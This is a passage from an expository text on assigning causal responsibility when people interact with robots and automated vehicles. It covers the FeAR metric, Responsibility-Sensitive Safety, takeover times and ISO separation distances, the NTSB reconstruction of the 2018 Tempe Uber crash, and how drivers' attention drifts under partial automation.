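People move continuously rather than in whole cells, so *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) lets each mover choose the strength and direction of an acceleration and hold it for a short period. All the accelerations open to a mover are plotted on a chart, with strength on one axis and direction on the other, and the chart is divided into small rectangles. A rectangle counts as feasible only if no acceleration inside it leads to a collision.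 The total area of the feasible rectangles replaces the number of feasible moves in the formula, which is otherwise unchanged.

In their opening example, a robot makes a U-turn in front of a pedestrian, who slows down to let it through. Both are expected to keep their speed and direction. The U-turn makes the pedestrian's feasible area 30% smaller than if the robot had kept going, so the robot scores 0.3. By slowing down, the pedestrian enlarges the robot's feasible area by 10% and scores −0.1.

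FeAR was then applied to twelve constructed cases. In one pair, two movers are on crossing paths. When the first brakes, it scores 0.1 towards the second because it stays in the way for longer. When it accelerates, it scores −0.2 because it clears the crossing sooner. An investigator who assumed that the faster mover was the aggressive one would be wrong here. In another case, two movers accelerate past each other on paths that never cross, so time to collision, a common measure of traffic danger, is undefined. Their FeAR scores are still 0.2 and 0.1, because each has made some swerves unsafe for the other.

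The affected mover's own action does not change the others' scores. In three of the cases, one mover is caught between a second coming up behind and a third cutting across in front. In the first it brakes and hits the one behind, in the second it accelerates gently and hits neither, and in the third it accelerates hard and hits the one in front. The other two movers score 0.2 and 0.1 in all three cases, so FeAR can detect near misses as well as collisions. A third party's action can change a score, though. In the 2023 grid version, a car that drives four cells towards the car ahead scores 0.7 when a third car is crossing in front of them, but only 0.4 for the same move when the third car stays where it is.

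George and colleagues also calculate the share of its feasible area that each mover keeps, compared with what it would have if everyone else behaved as expected. They treat this share as the mover's causal responsibility for its own path. When a follower accelerates into a leader who is braking lightly, the follower scores 0.5 towards the leader, who keeps 0.5, and the leader scores 0.2 towards the follower, who keeps 0.8. The researchers suggest using such figures to divide the cost of damage to each vehicle separately. However, when only two movers are involved and one reduces the other's options, the share the other keeps is always 1 minus the first one's score, so it adds no information.

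A robot can also use FeAR to plan. In a scene with eight movers, George and colleagues looked for the best next acceleration for one of them, given predictions of what the other seven would do. The best acceleration differed greatly depending on whether they minimised that mover's average FeAR score towards the others or its highest score towards any one of them. Minimising the average lets a robot severely restrict one person's movement if enough others benefit, while minimising the highest score protects whoever would be most restricted. An engineer has to choose between these rules before deploying the robot.

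With three movers, the causal responsibility scores need not add up to 1. In one of the twelve cases, two movers accelerate from opposite sides towards a third that is standing still. The third has no feasible action left, so its score stays at 0. The other two also score 0, because if either had stayed where it was, the other would still have hit the third. The scores therefore assign no causal responsibility to any mover, even though two of them together made the collision unavoidable.

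### When two movers block the same way

The problem of the two merging fires arises here too, because FeAR replaces one mover's action at a time and so works like a graded "but for" test. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, replace the actions of a whole group at once. In their formula, n_expected becomes the number of moves the affected mover would have if every group member had made its expected move.

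In another example, two robots cross closely in front of the same pedestrian, who has 10 feasible moves, and either robot would hit her on any of her four forward moves. In a second version, the first robot stops in the cell directly in front of her, blocking all four forward moves, and the second stops two cells beyond it, blocking only the two longest. She has 6 moves left in both versions.

| Robots whose moves are replaced by the expected ones | Both robots block the same four moves | First blocks four moves, second blocks two of those four |
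|---|---|---|
| First only | 6 moves, score 0 | 8 moves, score 0.25 |
| Second only | 6 moves, score 0 | 6 moves, score 0 |
| Both | 10 moves, score 0.4 | 10 moves, score 0.4 |

George and colleagues use such comparisons to define three basic kinds of influence:

- A mover has solo influence if its own score is positive, like the first robot in the second version.
- A mover has mediated influence if its own score is 0 but adding it to a group that already has a positive score raises the group's score. The second robot in the second version has this kind of influence, because its effect shows only once the first robot is out of the way.
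- Movers have coupled influence if each scores 0 alone but the group's score is positive, as with the two robots in the first version.

A fourth kind combines the last two: a group's coupled influence can itself be hidden behind other movers.

George and colleagues search for the smallest groups of movers that make a difference. Counting everyone nearby as responsible would also get rid of the zeros, but it would include movers who made no difference. Their algorithm first discards the courteous movers, then tests single movers, pairs and larger groups, and puts those that reduce the affected mover's options in a first tier. It then replaces the first tier's actions with the expected ones and searches again for influences that had been hidden. In the first version of the example, both robots are in the first tier. In the second version, only the first robot is, and the other is in the second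 tier. In this respect the search resembles the NESS test.

In the main example, a robot cuts through seven pedestrians in a grid scene and collides with four of them. The individual scores show the robot as assertive towards only three pedestrians, and two of the four it hits are not among them. In both cases, another pedestrian is blocking the same moves, so the robot's score is 0. The group version shows that the robot influences all seven. For one of the pedestrians the robot hits, the individual scores identify only one neighbour as assertive. The group version adds a coupled influence from the robot and a second neighbour, and a mediated influence from a third neighbour.

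By the same analysis, three pedestrians restricted the robot, one alone and two as a pair. This result depends heavily on the expected move, which in this scene is to stand still. Anyone walking along departs from that move and can therefore count as assertive, though few people would accept standing still as the norm for a pavement.

George and colleagues then generated 250 cases for each of three scenarios at an intersection, each with eight movers. In the "Aggressive" scenario, movers started in random places and pushed across. In "Directed", they started on the left and crossed gently to the right. In "Random", they started in the same places as in Directed but moved in any direction. They measured how many more movers the group version identified as assertive than the individual scores did. On average, the difference was largest in Aggressive and smallest in Random, and it shrank as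 the other movers got further from the affected mover. At larger distances it persisted only in Aggressive.

The group version always counts at least as many assertive movers as the individual scores do, because it also includes every influence a mover has alone. The simulations therefore show where the individual scores leave out the most movers, mainly in crowded scenes where many push in at once. They do not show that a court or a careful observer would name the additional movers. Unlike people in a crowd, the simulated movers also did not react to one another.

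### How the expected move can reverse the verdict

In one of the 2023 grid cases, two movers are in a narrow lane, one behind the other, with an empty cell between them. Both move one cell forward. Each then has 5 feasible moves. George and colleagues scored this under three norms.

| Move expected of both | Rear mover's score towards the front one | Front mover's score towards the rear one |
|---|---|---|
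| Stay put | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 |
| One cell forward | 0 | 0 |
| Two cells forward | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 |

If movers should stay put, the rear one counts as assertive because it has closed the gap that the front one could have stepped back into. If they should advance two cells, the rear one counts as courteous because it has held back. The front mover's label changes from courteous to assertive, although neither mover has done anything different.

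An example of the continuous version is a pedestrian who steps to the right to let an oncoming person through. The step is courteous if people normally hold their course. If they normally give way to the left, it is assertive, because it takes the space the other person needed.

People's everyday judgments about causes also depend on norms. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) discusses a professor and an administrative assistant who each take a pen. A problem follows that either could have prevented by leaving the pen. Only the professor broke a rule by taking one, and people tend to see the professor as more of a cause. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, explain such judgments by arguing that norms influence which alternatives seem relevant. It is easier to imagine the professor following the rule than the assistant giving up a permitted pen. Other researchers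 think the effect is a bias, in which people who want to blame someone exaggerate that person's causal role.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, answer the worry that causation becomes subjective if it depends on norms by separating two questions. What would happen under each possible change is objective, once suitable variables are chosen. Norms properly enter afterwards, in deciding which event to call the cause, a more specialised task closely tied to moral and legal responsibility. A lawyer who relies on a norm has to give reasons for it. However, *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that a modeller who is free to decide what counts as normal can make any claim that one event caused another come out false.

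Both points apply to FeAR. The counts in the lane are objective. The front mover has 5 moves, and would have had 6 if the rear one had stayed still or 4 if it had advanced two cells. A robot's manufacturer and an injured pedestrian could agree on all three numbers and still disagree about whether the robot was assertive. The safest source for the expected move is therefore a rule that existed before the accident, such as a traffic law or a factory floor plan showing who gives way. George and colleagues also suggest Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules for automated vehicles, and models of how pedestrians avoid each other. They regard designing acceptable norms as an open problem.

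If a calculation leaves out the norm, the question still has to be answered afterwards. *Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025) measures who resolves a conflict between two movers. It predicts how closely the two would pass if both kept their speed and direction. A mover's "Responsibility" is the share of the conflict it removes by slowing down or turning, so a high score is to its credit. "Engagement" is the share it adds. In simulations of a robot crossing a square with 20 pedestrians, the pedestrians typically did about 99% of the avoiding when the robot ignored them. A robot that reacted only within a metre did about 3% of the avoiding, and one that used the same avoidance rules as the pedestrians did about a third.

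Those figures show clearly who was accommodating whom; FeAR does not show this. But Probst and colleagues warn that the scores have no direct moral meaning. When a robot overtakes a slow walker from behind and steers round her, she scores 0, which is acceptable because she could not see the robot. If the robot keeps going and she has to jump aside, the robot scores 0, which is unacceptable. Distinguishing these cases requires a norm about who should look out for whom. The calculation also has a norm built in, since it treats keeping one's speed and direction as neutral.

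### What the scores leave out

FeAR measures causal responsibility, and George and colleagues say that blame also requires evidence about what people knew and intended. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, tested how much this matters to ordinary observers. Participants watched a red figure try to reach a star in a grid world while a blue figure moved boxes into or out of its way, then rated how responsible blue was for the result. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with how much difference blue had made, at 0.90 with what blue seemed to intend, and at 0.93 with a combination of the two. In a second experiment, where blue could also mislead red, these correlations were 0.86, 0.83 and 0.92.

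Participants who had seen blue help or hinder red in an earlier round held red more responsible for failing the next time. They rated its responsibility at 73 out of 100, compared with 44 among those who had not, apparently because they thought red should have learned. These judgments are about animated figures, and they show how people assign responsibility rather than how they ought to. But they agree with the knowledge condition that Porter and colleagues set for moral responsibility. A pedestrian who has met the same delivery robot every morning for a month can be expected to know more about how it behaves than one who has never seen it.

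FeAR does not account for that month, or even for the previous second, because it covers a single moment in which everyone acts at once. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a real crash in which this limitation would matter. One author's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry behind him hit his car and broke his neck. He recovered. The lorry was so heavy that its driver could not have prevented the collision by braking as well.

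The expected moves must not lead to a collision, so stopping at the yellow light can't be the expected move here, because the lorry hits any car that stops. If it were, the uncle would score 0 for doing what was expected. If the expected move is to drive on, nobody collides, and the uncle's braking left the lorry driver without a feasible action. The uncle then gets the maximum score of 1, even though he obeyed the law. If the lorry driver had been following too closely, the score would not count that choice, because it lies outside the moment being scored.

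The continuous version also treats movers as points that can accelerate equally well in any direction. That is a fair approximation for a pedestrian, but a car cannot slide sideways, so the calculation would include escapes that were impossible for the driver. George and colleagues say that vehicles and many wheeled robots will need a version that accounts for which way they are facing. All the evidence for FeAR so far comes from scenes that researchers constructed or generated at random, and its scores have not been compared with recorded accidents or observers' judgments.

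Given these gaps, the most defensible use of the scores is one that George and colleagues propose, which is to scan large sets of recorded movements for high scores and pass those cases to people who can examine knowledge, motives and law. If a robot scores 0.4, for example, an investigator can ask who programmed it to cut in front of people, though the score does not measure the robot's share of the blame.

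Finally, every feasible option counts equally. Losing four comfortable steps forward lowers the pedestrian's total as much as losing four awkward leaps backward. An option counts even if she cannot see it or has only half a second to find it.

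## Real-time constraints: when there is too little time to intervene

Whether the worker could practically have stopped the swinging panel depends on how much time he had and how much he needed.

### The time budget

Suppose the panel starts to swing when its corner is 1 metre from the passer-by's wrist, and the corner moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The worker has to notice the swing, understand that it will hit her, decide to stop the arm, and let go of the panel to press the button. The arm then needs some distance to stop. All of this must fit into the time before the collision:

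t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act + t_stop ≤ T

T is the time from the first usable sign of danger to the harm if the machine keeps its speed, so t_stop is the stopping distance divided by that speed. The intervention window is T − t_stop, and the four human steps must fit inside it.

If the worker needs 0.3 seconds to notice, 0.2 to understand, 0.2 to decide and 0.6 to reach the button, he takes 1.3 seconds. If the arm stops within 10 centimetres, its stopping time, t_stop, is 0.1 seconds. The total is 1.4 seconds, but he had only 1 second, so the corner hits her.

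At half the speed, T is 2 seconds. With the same braking force, the stopping distance falls to a quarter, or 2.5 centimetres, so t_stop is 0.05 seconds. The total is 1.35 seconds, which leaves the worker 0.65 seconds to spare with the same reaction time. The integrator's choice of speed limit therefore determined whether the worker could use the stop button in time. A warning light that came on as soon as the arm left its path could also have helped by alerting the worker sooner.

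### How long people take to resume control

Most of the evidence about how long people take to intervene comes from cars. In a conditionally automated car, the driver can do something else until the system asks them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles about these takeovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

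The review draws on an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover cases, in which the mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Four vehicle manufacturers reported another 1,143 takeovers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. One likely reason for the difference is that manufacturers' test drivers are already watching the road.

Takeover times vary considerably with circumstances. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Drivers also tend to take longer when they have more time available, so a takeover time measured in one situation may not apply to another.

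The slowest drivers matter most for safety, but an average is a poor guide to them because takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most are fairly short but a few are very long. In a hypothetical example, takeover times average 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and the system gives drivers 7 seconds, a common figure in experiments. About 1.6 drivers in 1,000 would take longer than 7 seconds if the times followed a symmetrical bell curve, compared with about 16 in 1,000 if they followed a lognormal curve, which is right-skewed.

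Those figures measure only the time until the driver's first input, after which the driver still has to steer or brake out of danger. Liang and colleagues therefore define the time budget as the takeover time plus a buffer. In one experiment they describe, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the rate the researchers had set. If a driver needs 4 of the 7 seconds as a buffer, only 3 are left for taking over, and about a third of the drivers on the lognormal curve would be too slow.

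Drivers may treat a very early takeover request as a false alarm and ignore it, so giving everyone much more time is not a complete solution. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting each driver's takeover time and adjusting the warning time to match. The manufacturer would still have to decide how many late takeovers to accept.

Drivers of Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road, often get no request to take over and have to notice the problem themselves. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from such systems on real roads and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was not about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction. They also cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-emergency takeovers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

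In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts took more than five seconds to resolve.

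The time to collision can keep falling even when the driver has acted in time. If the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. By Wang and Zhou's formula, it starts to rise only if the driver brakes harder than 10²/20 = 5 m/s² relative to the car ahead. But braking at just over half that rate avoids a collision if the car ahead keeps its speed. The finding does show that danger often continues to grow after a person has taken control. An investigator who assumes that the driver was in charge from the moment the system disengaged may blame the driver for a conflict that was already well advanced. The data also exclude drivers who should have taken over and never did, so they cannot show how often this happens.

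### Keeping a person and a robot arm apart

In a factory, engineers can avoid relying on human reactions by making the robot stop before anyone can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives a formula for the distance this requires. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification's requirements. In simplified form, the formula is

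S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + margins

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, which the specification takes to be 1.6 m/s unless the system measures it, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the safety system takes to detect the person and begin stopping the robot, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while stopping. The margins allow for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensors detect it.

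Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s and stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. The table shows the required separation before margins.

| Set-up | T_r | Robot speed | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sensors | 0.1 s | 1 m/s | 0.89 m |
| Slow sensors | 0.5 s | 1 m/s | 1.93 m |
| Slow sensors, robot at half speed | 0.5 s | 0.5 m/s | 1.33 m |
| A supervisor watches and presses a stop button | 1.5 s | 1 m/s | 4.53 m |

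The third row assumes the same braking force, so the robot stops in half the time and a quarter of the distance. The last row uses a person's reaction time instead of the sensors', and the robot would need more clear space than many workshops have.

At full speed, each extra tenth of a second in T_r adds 26 centimetres to the required distance. A line that the integrator painted on the floor 1.5 metres from the robot would be far enough away, before margins, only while T_r stayed below about a third of a second. A software update that slowed the sensors' response to half a second would make the line unsafe, even though nobody had moved it or changed the robot's speed. Whoever approved the update would have reduced the time available to intervene, perhaps without realising that this was a safety decision.

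In the panel case, an engineer would have to measure the distance from the panel's corner to the passer-by, since the corner could hit her. The formula could help protect her, but not the worker, who has to hold the panel to do his job.

### Using distance to assign fault

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which George and colleagues suggest as a source of expected moves, uses a similar calculation to decide who is at fault in a road accident. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company, to express the legal duty of care in mathematics. No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because others can always drive into it, so they aimed only for a self-driving car that never causes one.

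Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that each RSS rule has two parts. One is a condition that can be checked immediately, such as a minimum gap. The other is a "proper response", which is what the car must do to stay safe. For one car following another, the gap must be greater than

v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or greater than zero if this comes out negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the longest the rear car may take to respond. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds. The rear car then brakes at a comfortable rate, b_min, which is its proper response.

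Hasuo gives example values of 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max. The table uses these values to compare two cars with different response times, each following another car at 15 m/s (about 54 km/h).

| Part of the formula | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at 15 m/s before responding | 7.5 m | 22.5 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
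| Rear car's braking distance | 32 m | 40.5 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 14.1 m | 14.1 m |
| Minimum gap | 25.7 m | 51.2 m |

If both follow at 40 metres, the faster-reacting car has more than its minimum gap and can drive normally. The slower one is about 11 metres too close and should already be braking. If it drives on and hits the car ahead, it is at fault under RSS. The cars have the same speed and gap, so they are judged differently only because of their response times, which an engineer built in or measured. If a car relied on a driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to resume control, the minimum gap under the same formula would be about 86 metres.

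If the gap is large enough and the rear car makes the proper response, no collision can happen under the model's assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) checked this with a theorem prover for cars moving along a lane. In its version, the rear car is responsible for avoiding a collision when both cars are going the same way, and the two cars share the responsibility when they are driving towards each other.

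RSS also handles the yellow-light crash better than feasible action-space reduction does. Under RSS, the lorry driver's responsibility would depend on whether the lorry had kept a sufficient gap before the light changed, when the driver still had time to fall back.

But the verdict depends on the chosen values. If a regulator assumed that cars can brake at up to 10 m/s² rather than 8, the minimum gap in both columns would grow by 2.8 metres, and some drivers who had kept a proper distance would now count as too close. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say these values need to be settled with regulators. The proof also assumes that the car's sensors correctly detect what is ahead and where it is going. Hasuo suggests that a vehicle which follows the rules is not responsible for an accident, but that would be a poor conclusion if the vehicle had mistaken a pedestrian for something else.

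### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

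| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
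| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; can no longer steer round her; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
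| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected Herzberg early but did not determine that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to calculate her direction. The software also did not count crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing there, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

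Uber's engineers had included the one-second delay because they were worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², the system waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the system braked if its maximum permitted braking could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. By the time the alert sounded in Tempe, the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg.

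The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off when the car drove itself, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

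Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events. The tablet's records showed that she had not, and her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

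The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also named several contributing factors. Three were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address their tendency to become complacent, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. The others were Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

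The findings about Uber concern decisions managers made months before the crash. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its cars had cameras that faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, even though their reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two people in each car to one. The second person had logged events on a laptop and so may not have seen Herzberg, but Vasquez might have found it harder to watch television with a colleague beside her. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

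The NTSB does not assign blame or liability, so its "probable cause" finding is not a verdict on Vasquez. Prosecutors, however, charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, long after Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

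### Whether short windows move responsibility

The time budget suggests an argument for looking beyond the operator in cases like this:

1. People deserve blame for failing to stop a harm as it unfolds only if they could practically have stopped it.
2. They could practically have stopped it only if noticing, understanding, deciding and acting fitted inside the intervention window.
3. Other people decide much of the window's length in advance when they set speeds, alert thresholds, braking rules and staffing.
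4. Those people have time to think, and they know or can find out how long operators take to respond.
5. So when the window is too short for a competent, attentive operator, responsibility for the failure to intervene moves to the people who made it short, provided that they had a reasonable alternative.

The first premise is the control condition from Porter and colleagues, and the second applies it to time. The Tempe crash is good evidence for the third. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from where it would hit Herzberg. At nearly 45 mph, with the full braking that police measured at the site, it needed about 22 metres to stop, which left roughly 2.6 seconds to start braking. When Uber resumed testing, it limited its cars to 25 mph. At that speed the car would have needed about 7 metres to stop, leaving about 6 seconds to start braking.

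The fourth premise is plausible for Uber, because researchers had been measuring takeover times for years and the company knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. It will not be true in every case, because the time to intervene can also be short when a child runs out from behind a parked van, and a company that had chosen a sensible speed might have no reason to expect that. The conclusion therefore requires that a reasonable alternative existed. Uber had several, since after the crash it removed the braking delay, put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and installed cameras that alert operators who look away.

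One objection is that the operator in Tempe had enough time to intervene. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This estimate was cautious because it subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would have covered at full speed. The 2.6 seconds calculated above, counted from the end of the curve, accounts for the shorter braking distance. Vasquez was supposed to be watching the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot over the brake, so she should have needed less time than a driver who had been reading.

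Before braking for someone in the road, an operator must judge whether the car will brake by itself, which an ordinary driver does not have to do. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An operator who waited one second to see what the car would do would have used more than a third of the 2.6 seconds. The NTSB's estimate for an attentive driver may therefore somewhat overstate what an attentive operator could have done, but not by enough to show that intervention was impractical.

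An article in the Arizona State Law Journal asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone, to respond instantly. It would have been unreasonable if her first usable warning had been the alert, because that came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop. But her instructions were to watch the road, where Herzberg had been visible for several seconds.

Vasquez looked up about 1 second before impact, too late to prevent the crash, because even full braking would have taken about 1.1 seconds. Judged only from that moment, she lacked control and would not deserve blame. But she was out of time because of an earlier choice, made under no time pressure. Before the car reached a public road, she had put the phone where she could see it, although Uber had told her that phone use was forbidden. She met the control and knowledge conditions then, so she can be to blame for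 a crash that she could not have prevented in the final second.

The same reasoning applies to Uber's managers and engineers, who also made their decisions under no time pressure. Vasquez's choice to watch television does not remove their responsibility for leaving her unsupervised, especially as the NTSB found that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. Prosecuting only the operator may make her what some writers call a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled. That description only partly fits Vasquez, because she had more control than she used.

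A short window therefore excuses people for failing to act within it, but not for earlier choices that left them with less time. Even when the operator had enough time to intervene, the engineers may also be at fault.

The argument would apply in full if Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked lorry 1.2 seconds before impact. Full braking would have had to begin within about a tenth of a second, which is faster than anyone can react. Vasquez would have been just as wrong to watch television, and Uber could have disciplined her for it. But an attentive operator could not have stopped the car either, so her inattention would not have caused the death. Any blame for the death would depend on whether someone should have chosen a lower speed for a street with parked lorries.

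## How people and robots change each other's behaviour over time

How quickly the worker notices a swinging panel depends partly on what he has grown used to. When the arm moves at half speed, he can stop it in time only if he looks at the far corner within 0.65 seconds of the start of a swing. Suppose that in his first week he glances there every half-second, so he always sees a swing in time. After a month of smooth carries, he glances there only every 3 seconds, and his chance of seeing a swing in time falls to about one in five. The arm, its speed and the stop button have not changed, and watching the corner is still his job.

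Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents*, describe such changes formally. In simplified form, an interaction is reciprocal if each party's next state depends on both parties' current states:

person's next state = f(person now, robot now)

robot's next state = g(robot now, person now)

Influence is unilateral if the robot affects the person but the person does not affect the robot. Kuehn and colleagues argue that training fixes most robots' abilities before deployment, so the people and the workplace do the adapting. They call this "steamrolling". Their main evidence is an estimate that 35% of computer science abstracts now have the style of a language model, so for robots the claim is still a prediction. Robots also change when manufacturers update their software, but a person who has just adjusted to the old behaviour may not have asked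 for the update or know about it.

### Attention when automation rarely fails

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the automation. But vigilance experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something where very little happens. Operators also monitor a system less effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

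Taking over is also difficult, because something has usually gone wrong by then and the operator needs more skill than usual but has had little chance to practise. Someone out of practice may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Operators also need time to work out what the process is doing, and those who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

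Two month-long studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology show how drivers' attention changes. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes one that followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot. The car monitored their attention by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a reminder, then sounded stronger alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

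The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations to stronger alarms fell by 64%, so each reminder was about 70% less likely to escalate. But around the time of the alerts, drivers looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. A manufacturer that counted only escalations might wrongly conclude that its customers had become more attentive.

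Mueller and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Finding windows of opportunity* that the drivers had learned the warning sequence and found gaps in it for other activities. Tesla's engineers designed the reminder to keep people attentive, but drivers developed their own routine of nudging the wheel between looks at a phone. Bainbridge had similarly noticed that control room operators who had to log readings to stay alert could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

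The other study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), analysed video of 29 people driving Volvos with Pilot Assist, which controls speed and steering. Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the research, so there were three groups of drivers. The first two groups were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group was often distracted throughout, for more than 30% of the time Pilot Assist was on, according to IIHS.

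It is unclear why the third group differed. Its cars had newer software, and the researchers had recruited people who drove more on highways. Its training also emphasised the automation's benefits, whereas the other groups' training emphasised its limits. The cause matters for responsibility because the manufacturer chooses the software, while whoever introduces drivers to the car chooses the training.

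Not all the evidence points to inattention. Joel Cooper and colleagues found that automation did not by itself increase fatigue in everyday driving, since people tended to use it when driving was already easy. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* describes an experiment in which partial automation increased drivers' workload, possibly because they paid more attention to the road. However, people who know they are in an experiment may well watch the road more carefully than they would while commuting after weeks of using the automation.

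A driver whose attention has drifted still knows he should watch the road and can look up at any time. However, he may not realise how rarely he looks, and if nothing prompts him, he cannot use the control he has. The safety driver in Tempe, by contrast, knew she was watching her phone.

### Overtrust

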